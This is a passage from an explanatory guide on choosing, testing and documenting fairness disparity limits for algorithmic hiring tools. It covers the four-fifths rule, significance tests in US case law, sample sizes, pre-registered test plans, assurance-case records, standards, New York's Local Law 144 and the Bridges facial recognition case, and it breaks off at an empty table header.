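The choice of test is also open to some argument. According to an article from IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, the same data can produce at least five different z values. For the hypothetical employer, three common versions give 2.98, 3.04 and 3.11. All three exceed 1.96, so they lead to the same conclusion, but in a case close to 1.96 the conclusion could depend on which version an expert prefers.

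### How often the four-fifths rule errs

Researchers noticed the rule's statistical problems soon after federal agencies adopted it. In 1979 Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated the rule's error rates and concluded that it would miss many cases of discrimination and wrongly flag a substantial share of fair practices. Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, published the same year, calculated exact probabilities for employers that fill a fixed number of places.

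Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers that screen applicants in two stages. In their first set of simulations, majority and minority applicants had identical distributions of ability, so any finding of adverse impact was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and an employer that passed 10% or 30% of applicants, the 4/5ths rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time. Adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms.

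The second set of simulations used the average score differences that earlier studies had found between groups. An employer that gave a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview fell below the four-fifths threshold about 75% of the time. The significance test reduced these flagged results less than in the first set, as it should, because the simulated groups differed.

The error rate depends heavily on sample size. Suppose the hypothetical employer's tool gave everyone the same 27.4% chance of selection. With 1,000 men and 600 women, one sex's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in under 1% of rounds, but with 100 men and 60 women, that would happen in about 40% of rounds. The smaller employer would also miss real disparities. If the true selection rates were 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.7, it would still pass about a third of the time.

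Adding a significance test reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that real gaps are missed. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several significance tests and found that they had limited value because of their low power, meaning they often fail to detect a gap that exists, so an employer with 30 applicants can't solve this problem by finding a better test.

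### What US courts count as significant

American courts usually express significance in standard deviations, which here means the same thing as z. The convention comes from a footnote in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of residents were Mexican-American. The U.S. Supreme Court calculated that random selection would produce about 688 Mexican-Americans among the 870 people the county had summoned over 11 years, but there were 339. The standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said that, in samples this large, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

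Later that year, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the footnote to employment in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Most federal courts have since settled on 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 5% significance level. They disagree about whether a claimant must also show that the gap is large enough to matter.

*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) is the clearest appeals ruling that a claimant does not have to show a violation of the four-fifths rule. Between 1999 and 2006, the Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs. The tests came back positive for 55 of 4,222 samples from Black employees and 30 of 10,835 from white employees. The pass rates were therefore 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, and the trial judge threw out the claim because that was far above four-fifths. But Black employees tested positive almost five times as often, and the gap was more than seven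 standard deviations from what chance would predict.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed the judge on this point. It took the case for a size requirement seriously, because a tiny gap is less likely to conceal deliberate discrimination and an employer that tries to remove one may find it hard to tell whether the new practice is any better. But the court objected mainly because nobody could define practical significance precisely enough for judges and juries to apply it. How much a gap matters also depends on what people lose, since losing some marks on one part of a promotion exam is less serious than being fired as an illegal drug user.

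The court also thought that the other requirements of a disparate impact claim already screened out most claims over small gaps. Small gaps are rarely statistically significant without a lot of data. Even when they are, an employer can defend a practice that its business needs, and a claimant who relies on a very large sample to prove a small gap has to show, with equal confidence, that an alternative would shrink it. The court questioned why an employer should keep a practice that serves no sufficient business need just because it harms few people.

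Other courts have discounted gaps for being small. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found a statistically significant gap in a police promotion exam too limited to count. The Fifth Circuit called a gap of 4.5 points trivial in *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993). Maatman and Riley (2014), writing for employers, contrast *Jones* with the approach of the Tenth Circuit, which considers practical significance. The Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that the first step of a claim requires a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, think this may have settled that practical significance is not required, although the remark was arguably not part of the ruling. They dislike this result because a hiring algorithm can process so many applicants that almost any gap becomes statistically significant. They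 would replace fixed significance tests with a flexible test of reasonableness.

*Jones* is persuasive about courts, which would have to invent a size requirement after the fact. But an organisation setting its own disparity limit can decide beforehand how large a gap matters for a particular decision and give its reasons. It should still expect a US claimant to argue that a statistically significant gap inside the limit is enough to start a case.

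### Choosing a pass rule

An organisation that sets a limit of 0.8 also needs a pass rule, which determines whether a system passes when the estimate is uncertain. The table applies four such rules to the hypothetical employer's original tool, to the revised tool that ignores employment gaps (290 of 1,000 men and 148 of 600 women, with an interval of 0.72 to 1.01), and to the small and large samples above.

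| Pass rule | Original tool, 0.767 | Revised tool, 0.85 | 30 applicants, 0.67 | 200,000 applicants, 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate: pass if the observed ratio is at least 0.8 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Lower confidence bound: pass if the whole 95% interval is at least 0.8 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Size and significance: fail only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
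| Significance alone: fail if the gap is significant | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Judging a tool by its point estimate splits the risk of error fairly evenly between wrongly failing it and wrongly passing it. With 1,600 applicants, a tool whose true ratio is 0.9 fails about 8% of the time, and one whose true ratio is 0.7 passes about 7% of the time. A tool whose true ratio is 0.8 passes about half the time.

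Under the lower-bound rule, the organisation bears the risk because it has to prove that its system is good enough, as manufacturers would under the FDA's oximeter draft. Having little data makes this harder, which gives the organisation a reason to collect more. But a small employer may never have enough data to pass, even if its tool is fair.

The size-and-significance rule moves the risk to applicants, since an employer with little data almost always passes. According to Cohen Milstein's *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule*, a bill proposed in California in 2020 would have written this rule into law and given a safe harbour to any selection tool that met the four-fifths threshold. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents claimants, called the idea bad policy. A hypothetical case from the First Circuit supports that view. A police force fires 90 of its 500 Black officers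 and none of its 1,200 white officers. Since 82% of the Black officers and all of the white officers keep their jobs, the ratio is 0.82 and the policy passes the four-fifths test.

The lower bound is the most defensible choice for a developer that can gather more test data before release, because the developer controls how much evidence there is. An employer with a few dozen applicants a year is better off allowing a third result, "not enough data", and deciding in advance how to respond to it, perhaps by having a person review every rejection until it has more data. Under this approach, the original tool's result against the 0.8 limit is also inconclusive, but the gap itself is significant, so the employer should still investigate the cause.

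### How many applicants a test needs

An organisation can work out before a test whether it has any real chance of passing. De Corte and Lievens (2005), in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*, derive the exact distribution of the ratio for this purpose. A simpler approximation for the lower-bound rule, with equal numbers in both groups and an 80% chance of passing, is:

n = [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] × [2.8 / ln(R / 0.8)]²

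Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the expected selection rates, and R is the expected ratio between them. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 95% interval and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

If both true rates are 30%, the test needs about 735 people in each group. If the true rates are 30% and 27%, a ratio of 0.9, it needs about 2,850 in each group, because the ratio is closer to the limit and must be estimated more precisely. With the hypothetical employer's 1,000 men and 600 women, a tool with equal true rates would have about an 81% chance of passing, but a tool with a true ratio of 0.9 would have only about a 30% chance.

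Testing a ratio takes far more data when employers are selective. If both selection rates are 3% instead of 30%, the number of people needed in each group rises from 735 to about 10,200. Testing a difference takes less data when rates are low. As Raghavan and Kim point out, it takes less data to distinguish 0.1% from 5.1% than to distinguish 50% from 55%. The size of the smaller group matters most. With both rates at 30%, testing the ratio requires at least about 370 women, however many men are added.

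### Results that depend on the analyst's choices

An analyst who is free to choose the comparison after seeing the data can often get the verdict the organisation wants without falsifying anything. In *Hazelwood*, the size of the shortfall depended on which labour market was used. The school district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. In the city and county together, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the expected number was about 62 and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. In the county alone, 5.7% were Black, so the expected number was about 23 and the shortfall was under two standard deviations. The district argued for the county figure because the city made special efforts to employ Black teachers. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which labour market was the right one.

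The time window can matter just as much. In the Boston drug tests, the gap was 0.81 standard deviations in 2001, 4.41 in 2002 and 1.95 in 2006, just below the usual threshold. Only three of the eight years were significant separately, but the gap for all eight years combined was more than seven standard deviations. The department objected that it had tested many of the same officers repeatedly, so the pooled results were not independent. The First Circuit rejected that objection because the department had barely developed it. The court also did not let the officers demand a separate justification for each of more than a dozen versions of the test, because they had pooled eight years of tests to prove the gap.

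Developers also have choices that an employer with a list of past decisions does not, such as how to split the data for testing. Suppose a developer holds back a random fifth of the hypothetical employer's data, 200 men and 120 women. The ratio in the full data is 0.767, but about 40% of such splits would show a ratio of 0.8 or more. A developer who tries a new split after each failure will soon find one that passes.

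Trying several models has a similar effect. A tool with a true ratio of 0.75 has about a 24% chance of scoring 0.8 or better on a sample the size of the employer's. If a developer tests five such tools on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. Testing them all on the same sample lowers that figure but doesn't remove the problem, because the tool with the best score will still tend to be the one that benefited most from chance. Raghavan and Kim add that where a test depends on statistical significance, a firm can improve its chance of passing by using a smaller dataset.

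The remedy is to make these choices before anyone sees the results. A dated test plan should name:

- the groups, and which ones the analyst may merge if they are small;
- the applicants who count, the stage of the process and the time window;
- the measure, the decision cut-off, the limit and the pass rule;
- how many models the developer may compare, and on which data.

Someone outside the development team should keep a final test set and release it only once, to test the chosen model. If the developer has to change the testing plan, for example because a data source turns out to be broken, it should report the results under both versions. A plan can't stop an organisation from choosing an applicant pool that makes its system look good, but it lets others see and question that choice.

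### Missing and inferred demographic data

All these calculations assume that the employer knows each applicant's group. Suppose another 100 people had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had selected 30 of them. If those 30 were all women and the other 70 all men, the ratio would be 0.95. If the 30 were all men and the 70 all women, it would be 0.64. So missing answers from 6% of applicants create about as much uncertainty as sampling does, and a larger sample with the same share of missing answers would not reduce the uncertainty they create. Neither extreme is likely, but dropping these applicants and reporting 0.767 assumes that people who don't state their sex are like those who do. The employer should report the range as well.

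Some organisations guess the missing information. First names give a rough indication of sex. For race, US analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

Wrong guesses about people's groups tend to make gaps look smaller. If the hypothetical employer guessed sex from names and was right for 90% of each sex, it would label 640 people as women, 100 of them actually men. The measured selection rates would be 29.6% for men and 24.1% for women, and the ratio would rise from 0.767 to 0.815, so the tool would appear to pass because of bad labels. This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected. A person's neighbourhood can affect both the guess about their race and their score, and then the measured gap can be too small or too large.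 An organisation that relies on guesses should ask a random sample of people how they identify, measure how often the guesses are wrong, and correct the ratio.

### Many groups and repeated checks

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a completely fair system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons the cut-off becomes 0.25%, so the hypothetical employer's gap, with a p-value of 0.24%, would only just remain significant. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags, which suits an organisation deciding where to investigate.

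These corrections protect the organisation but cause tests to miss more real gaps. Under the lower-bound rule, they aren't needed to protect applicants because the system has to pass for every group, though that requirement also makes a fair system more likely to fail for at least one group.

The four-fifths rule has a similar problem because it compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. If ten groups of 100 applicants all have a true selection rate of 30%, the highest observed rate will on average be about 37% and the lowest about 23%, a ratio of 0.62. Greenberg calculated how many applicants each group would need, for up to ten groups, to keep this chance variation within the four-fifths limit.

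Repeated checks after deployment increase the chance of a false alarm. An employer that runs a significance test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Monthly samples are also small. If the hypothetical employer's 1,600 applicants arrived evenly over a year, a month with the same selection rates would give an interval of about 0.42 to 1.40.

A rolling 12-month average is steadier but slower to show a change. Suppose men's selection rate stays at 30% while women's falls overnight from 27% to 21%, so the true ratio drops from 0.9 to 0.7. With applications spread evenly, the rolling ratio would take six months to reach 0.8, and by then the employer would have turned away 18 more women than it would have at the old rate. The employer could keep the annual figure for its formal verdict and use a more sensitive monthly signal only to prompt a closer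 look. Some changes call for a new test straight away, such as a new version of the model, a different cut-off or a move into another city. Jafta and colleagues' simulations suggest that the employer should re-examine the threshold as well as the tool after such changes.

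## Writing the justification down

By the time the hypothetical employer has a test result, it has made a dozen decisions about its disparity limit, and most of them have not been written down. Engineers in fields such as aviation have long set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions supporting it.

The official British description for AI is ICO's *Annexe 5*. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, regulates data protection in the UK. It is reviewing this guidance after a change in the law.) The main parts look like this for the hypothetical employer:

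| Part | What it contains | The employer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The broad aim | The screening tool treats men and women fairly |
| Claim | A property the system needs if it is to meet the goal | The tool keeps the impact ratio at 0.8 or above |
| Context | Scope, definitions and conditions of use | The tool chooses whom to interview, with one cut-off for everyone |
| Justification | Why the team chose this claim and how it serves the goal | Why selection rates matter here, and why the limit is 0.8 |
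| Argument | The reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence | The applicants in the test resemble future ones, so the result should carry over |
| Evidence | Data and documents | The test report and the panel's minutes |

The justification for the limit needs its own entry because a test cannot supply it. The employer has to defend two claims, that 0.8 is an acceptable limit for this use and that the tool meets it. A test report showing a ratio of 0.85 supports only the second, since the tool would also have passed with a limit of 0.6. Support for the first has to come from elsewhere, such as a count of the interviews women would lose at each limit and the panel's reasons for accepting one of them.

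### Two methods for fairness

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) object in *Fair by design* that developers tend to reduce fairness to a statistic and check it only around release. Their method divides an AI project into design, development and deployment, with four stages in each, and the team supports its claims about fairness at every stage. The team starts with the claim "the system is fair" and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. The team can use free software to build the argument and a map to find claims to consider.

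Kaas and colleagues illustrated the method with a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers used 42,000 patient records from Bradford, England. Going through the stages exposed several choices that still needed justification. The developers picked types of model that were common in diabetes research. They judged the models by overall accuracy and a related score because those were the defaults in their software, and they filled gaps in the records with averages from other patients. Kaas and colleagues do not call any of these choices unfair, but they want each one justified in the assurance case.

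They pay less attention to thresholds. They want evidence that the team has set appropriate thresholds for updating or withdrawing the system, and that someone qualified can start an update, but they don't propose a figure or a way to defend one. They also warn against relying on clinicians to notice when the system needs updating, because clinicians may not see its overall performance. Similarly, a recruiter can't see an impact ratio in a single shortlist.

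The illustration is good evidence that the method finds missing reasons. It can't show that the method makes systems fairer, because Kaas and colleagues did not compare the system's accuracy across patient groups or compare the project with one run differently.

*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) adds continuous monitoring. First, a team from several disciplines and stakeholder groups agrees on the goal and the claims. Software then keeps collecting evidence from test results and from documents that developers already write, such as model cards, which summarise a model's purpose, performance and limits. For each group and fairness measure, the paper's template has fields for the value, the threshold and whether a higher value is better. It has no separate field for the reason behind the threshold, so a team would have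 to put that in the notes.

The researchers applied the method to a language model that rates financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They worried that it might favour news from richer regions, so they tested it on Indian financial news, with 8,987 items in each category. Its accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.88 reported for its original data, but they found no significant difference between groups on three standard fairness measures.

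Sabuncuoglu and colleagues also looked at single articles. The model rated a report of a 97% collapse in car registrations as positive, with complete confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" made no difference, but deleting a sentence about 1.68 million new cars changed the rating to negative. They concluded that the model was unreliable here rather than biased against a region, and logged the problem for other teams.

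That result is a good reason to record a performance floor alongside a disparity limit. A record listing only the gaps between groups would have shown no problem, although the model was wrong about 43% of the time. But Sabuncuoglu and colleagues do not state how large a gap they would have accepted, so neither trial involved a team defending a particular number. An organisation that adopts either method has to set and justify its own limit.

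### A record for the hypothetical employer

Here is a complete record for the employer's limit. The panel, its reasons and the dates are invented, like the employer.

| Entry | What the employer writes |
|---|---|
| Measure | Impact ratio of selection rates at the screening stage. We cannot calculate true positive rates because we never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. |
| Groups | Men and women. A separate record covers race and ethnic group. |
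| Number | 0.8 |
| Source | Our panel's judgement, compared with the EEOC's four-fifths guideline, 29 CFR 1607.4(D), in force on the date below. |
| Limits of the source | The guideline is a screening rule and does not define the largest acceptable gap. There is little record of why it uses 80%. |
| Reason | If the tool selects 30% of men, 0.8 allows up to 36 fewer interviews per 600 women than the men's rate would give them. Six of nine panel members accepted this for now, because rejected applicants can apply again within a year and because we cannot yet test a stricter limit reliably. |
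| Rejected alternatives | A ratio of 0.9 would allow at most 18 fewer interviews, but a tool with equal true rates would pass only about 27% of the time, compared with 81% at 0.8. A ratio of 0.7 would be easier to pass but would allow 54 fewer interviews. A five-point difference would let women's rate fall to 5% if men's fell to 10%. |
| Who deliberated | Four recent applicants (two of them rejected), two recruiters, two managers and the head of personnel, who could adopt the result. A statistician advised. Nobody took part who had considered applying and decided against it. First answers ran from 0.7 to 1.0. |
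| Dissent | Both rejected applicants wanted 0.9 because 36 lost interviews seemed too many. One manager wanted to check the tool against job performance before setting any limit. |
| Date fixed | 2 February 2026. We first calculated the tool's ratio on 1 June 2026. |
| Pass rule | Pass if the whole 95% confidence interval is at least 0.8, and fail if all of it is below 0.8. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and we investigate if the gap is statistically significant. |
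| Result | The tool selected 300 of 1,000 men and 138 of 600 women. The ratio is 0.767 and the interval is 0.64 to 0.91, so the result is inconclusive. The gap is significant, so we are investigating. |
| What happens on failure | The head of personnel suspends the tool for new rounds. We look for the cause and for an equally accurate model with less impact. We do not alter finished lists or use separate cut-offs for men and women. During an investigation, a recruiter reviews every rejection. |
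| Triggers for review | One year passes. We change the model, the cut-off, the type of job or the location. The law changes, or the EEOC rescinds its guideline. We have data on 3,300 applicants of each sex, enough to test a limit of 0.9. |

The last figure comes from the sample-size formula that gave 735 people per group for a limit of 0.8.

The reason is the entry most open to criticism. Someone who needs a job may be unable to wait a year. The employer also chose the limit partly because a stricter one would be hard to test. The FDA's oximeter limits have the same weakness, since they partly reflected what a small study could detect. A critic can at least find the weak point in this record without guessing, and under the final trigger the employer must reconsider the limit once it has enough data.

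The record also helps the employer describe its tool accurately. Suppose the employer switches to the revised version, which ignores employment gaps and reached 0.85 on the same applicants.

| Weak | Defensible |
|---|---|
| "We meet the EEOC standard." | "In a test on earlier applicants, our revised tool selected women at 85% of the men's rate (95% interval 0.72 to 1.01). Our own limit is 0.8, which we set in February 2026 before testing any tool. The result is inconclusive, and we will test again after the next round." |

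The weak sentence cites a standard that does not exist, and it leaves out the measure, the date and the uncertainty.

### What the standards ask for

None of the main documentation standards supplies a disparity limit, but one comes close to requiring the record described above. ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, is a technical specification from two international standards bodies, first published in October 2024. The text put to a final vote that summer requires an organisation to set its tolerances before it evaluates a system, justify them in its documentation and state them in a testable form. It also requires the organisation to name the stakeholders who took part in the decision, and those stakeholders to indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The test report has to include criteria for repeating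 the tests.

These tolerances concern "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives the right results, so they suit a limit on error rates better than one on selection rates. The employer could follow the same steps for its ratio, but it would also need a tolerance for the tool's accuracy.

*AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, first edition, May 2025) uses "threshold" differently, to mark a use of AI as sensitive or restricted so that the organisation reviews it more closely. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, organisations should base these thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholder expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art. The standard is more useful for deciding when to review a fairness limit. Its final draft lists changes in a system's users, data, performance, location and applicable law as reasons to reassess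 the system, and advises doing so before making the change.

IEEE (2024), the engineers' association, has a standard on bias, 7003, which includes criteria for selecting validation data and guidelines for stating which uses the developer has validated an algorithm for. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, highlights the standard's "bias profile", a running record of decisions about identifying bias, assessing risks and reducing them. A disparity limit and the reason for it would fit well in that record.

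The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST asks organisations to set their own risk tolerance, evaluate fairness, and document both the tolerance and the results. In July 2025 the White House recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so anyone citing it should name the version.

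An employer that follows TS 12791 and borrows the review triggers from 42005 will have most of what it needs for a written justification. A provider could also reuse much of that content in the technical documentation the EU's AI Act will require.

### Reasons written after the result

Anyone who has seen a ratio of 0.767 can find reasons for a limit of 0.75, such as a small sample or worse ratios at other employers. These reasons may be true, but they would have supported a limit of 0.7 just as well if the ratio had been 0.72.

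US courts have faced this problem in disputes over hiring tests. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill hired a psychologist four months before trial to validate its tests. The Supreme Court found several faults in the study and warned that judges should take great care with studies "so closely controlled by an interested party in litigation".

To show that it didn't write its justification in hindsight, an employer can send the record to an outside auditor as soon as the panel finishes, which gives the record a date that is hard to dispute. It can also keep every later version. If it has been using a threshold that nobody justified at the time, it can still write a justification now, as long as it states when it adopted the threshold and when it wrote the justification. It should then judge the tool on the next round of applicants, whose results nobody has seen.

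### Privilege and disclosure

In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. This suits a private search for problems, but a justification is useful only if others can read it. An employer that relies on its analysis in court will probably have to disclose even the parts that hurt its case.

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. A claimant who obtains the applicant data can therefore calculate the ratio of 0.767 without seeing the lawyers' work.

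The employer can deal with this by putting its lawyers' advice about legal risk in a privileged memo and recording the measure, the threshold, the reasons and the results in an ordinary business document that it expects to show to others. It should keep the two separate from the start, because copying a lawyer into a discussion does not turn a business decision into legal advice.

Some evidence is sensitive for other reasons, for example because it contains applicants' personal data or a supplier's trade secrets. The ICO suggests giving the people affected a summary and keeping the sensitive evidence in a repository that only certain overseers, assessors and auditors can open. A court could still order the employer to disclose that evidence.

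### Records that help the other side

A candid record gives a claimant evidence that the employer knew in June that the gap was statistically significant, and that two members of its own panel thought the limit too lax. US evidence rules generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it, but the company may struggle to use the same document in its defence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a routine business record because its main use was in litigation. A record that an employer keeps for every system is therefore safer than one it writes when a claim is already likely.

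The applicant data would still exist if an employer chose to write nothing, as some will. Under the Uniform Guidelines, agencies may draw an inference from missing records, and in California a lack of testing can count against an employer.

The most damaging record shows an employer finding a problem and then ignoring it. If the hypothetical employer wrote "we are investigating" and did nothing more, it would be better off without the document. It should promise only what it will do and log each step it takes. It should also state only what it knows, such as "Women's selection rate was 76.7% of men's, and chance is an unlikely explanation." It should not write "The tool discriminates," because that is a legal conclusion that the figures do not establish.

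Recording dissent is less risky for an employer than it looks, because the employer can show that it heard the objection and explain why it decided otherwise. Even so, a candid record could make an employer lose a case it would have won if it had written less down, though that could be a good outcome for an applicant whom a bad tool rejected.

### One unsupported claim

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that this safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it worked amid a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

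A fairness case can go wrong in the same way. An employer could collect an audit report, a signed test plan and a year of monitoring data to show that its tool meets a limit of 0.8, but have nothing to support the claim that 0.8 is acceptable. The ICO calls a claim accepted without further backing an assumption. Every argument needs some assumptions, but in a diagram they can look as well supported as tested claims. Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If a goal depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

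A template can help a team notice what is missing from its justification. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* offers one for digital mental health technology, with separate arguments about reducing bias, avoiding exclusion, avoiding discrimination and having an equitable impact. The template requires developers to explain their choice of statistical measures, and a team could add its reason for the threshold there. The Institute warns against using the template as a compliance checklist, since a team could fill in every box without having a good reason in any of them.

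A stronger safeguard is to have someone who did not write the case look for flaws in it. The reviewer marks every assumption and asks whether the goal would still be justified if that assumption were false. In the hypothetical employer's record, the reviewer could start with the panel's belief that a lost interview matters less because rejected applicants can apply again. The employer could check this by counting how many rejected applicants reapply and how many of those get an interview.

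## How thresholds have fared when challenged

Courts and regulators have rarely ruled on whether an organisation chose the right disparity limit. They more often ask whether it tested its system, what it found and what it did about the result. Many organisations fail on those questions before anyone examines the limit itself.

### New York's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish a summary of their bias audits but sets no pass mark. An employer could post an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using its tool without breaking this particular law.

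*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the city's 2023 rules, which require auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The Uniform Guidelines never required the combined ratios. Auditors calculate the ratios from records of the tool's past use, usually by the employer but sometimes by others.

For a tool that sorts people into yes and no, auditors compare selection rates in the usual way. For a tool that gives scores, they replace the selection rate with a scoring rate:

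Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of all applicants / everyone in the group

Scoring above the median is a poor substitute for being selected, because few employers interview half of their applicants. The hypothetical employer selects only the top 27%. If men's and women's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, selection rates of 30% for men and 23% for women imply that about 532 of the 1,000 men and 268 of the 600 women score above the median. Those scoring rates are 53.2% and 44.7%, a ratio of 0.84. The employer could publish that ratio even though the ratio of its actual selection rates is 0.767.

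In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in real data. They work for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, and they examined ten scoring models from a recruitment firm with 77,460 candidates. The firm passed anyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. They tested each model by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, whether the ratio fell below 0.8 depended on whether they used the median score or the firm's real cut-off. In three of the four, it fell below 0.8 only at the real cut-off, so an auditor following the city's formula, which uses the median, would have missed it.

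Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. Either would help a software supplier that doesn't know where its customers will set the cut-off, but an employer that knows its own cut-off can just calculate the ratio there.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the legally required notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing has no tool or is hiding a bad audit.

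The published audits can't show how common ratios below 0.8 are, since an employer with a low ratio has an obvious reason not to publish it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected these audits while building audit software that their company sells. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists demographic coverage and data reliability among the audits' problems.

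In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the comptroller's team found 17 potential instances at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints.

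The department agreed to most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the enforcement gaps in August as a sign of where regulation is heading. Employers can expect more checks on whether they have published an audit, but stricter enforcement won't define an acceptable ratio.

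Some auditors ask for more than the ratio. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria on governance and risk assessment, which it treats as prerequisites for a rigorous calculation. An auditor who follows it would at least find out who in the company is responsible for a low ratio.

### Bridges and the duty to check

Unlike Local Law 144, the public sector equality duty in Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics, such as race and sex.

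Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, used the duty to challenge South Wales Police's pilot of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police Press Summary* (2020) describes software that takes faces from a camera feed, compares them with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. If the software finds no match, it deletes the face automatically.

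Bridges won in August 2020 even though there was no evidence that the software was biased, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) explains. The police lost on this ground because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as a decision about whether the government or the person affected has to test for bias. The court put that burden on the government.

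In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected two arguments that other organisations still use. The first was that the supplier had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this was understandable but held that it did not discharge the duty, which a public authority cannot delegate. The police also argued that an officer checked every alert before anyone acted on it, but the court did not consider that enough, since people make mistakes too.

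The system also deleted faces automatically to protect privacy, so the police did not know the race or sex of everyone it had scanned. They knew whom it had wrongly flagged, but without those totals they could not calculate a false positive rate for each group.

The duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision, not the outcome. According to Goudie's *PSED* (2020), the court takes process seriously because it tends to produce better decisions and because it makes authorities accountable to the public even when the outcome would have been the same. Garden Court Chambers' *The Public Sector Equality Duty* (2021) lists the principles judges apply from an earlier case, *Bracking* (2013). These include that an authority should assess the risk before it decides, not as a "rearguard action", and that a record of the steps it took is important evidence.

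An authority could therefore meet the duty even if a judge would have chosen a different limit, but it could breach the duty by adopting a sensible limit without thinking about it.

### The police database cut-off

Police forces across the UK also use facial recognition after a crime. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each photo a similarity score and returns only those above a cut-off as possible matches.

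The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. It photographed 401 volunteers and hid their pictures among roughly 180,000 real custody photos. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results at five cut-offs:

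| Cut-off | Right person found | False match: all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
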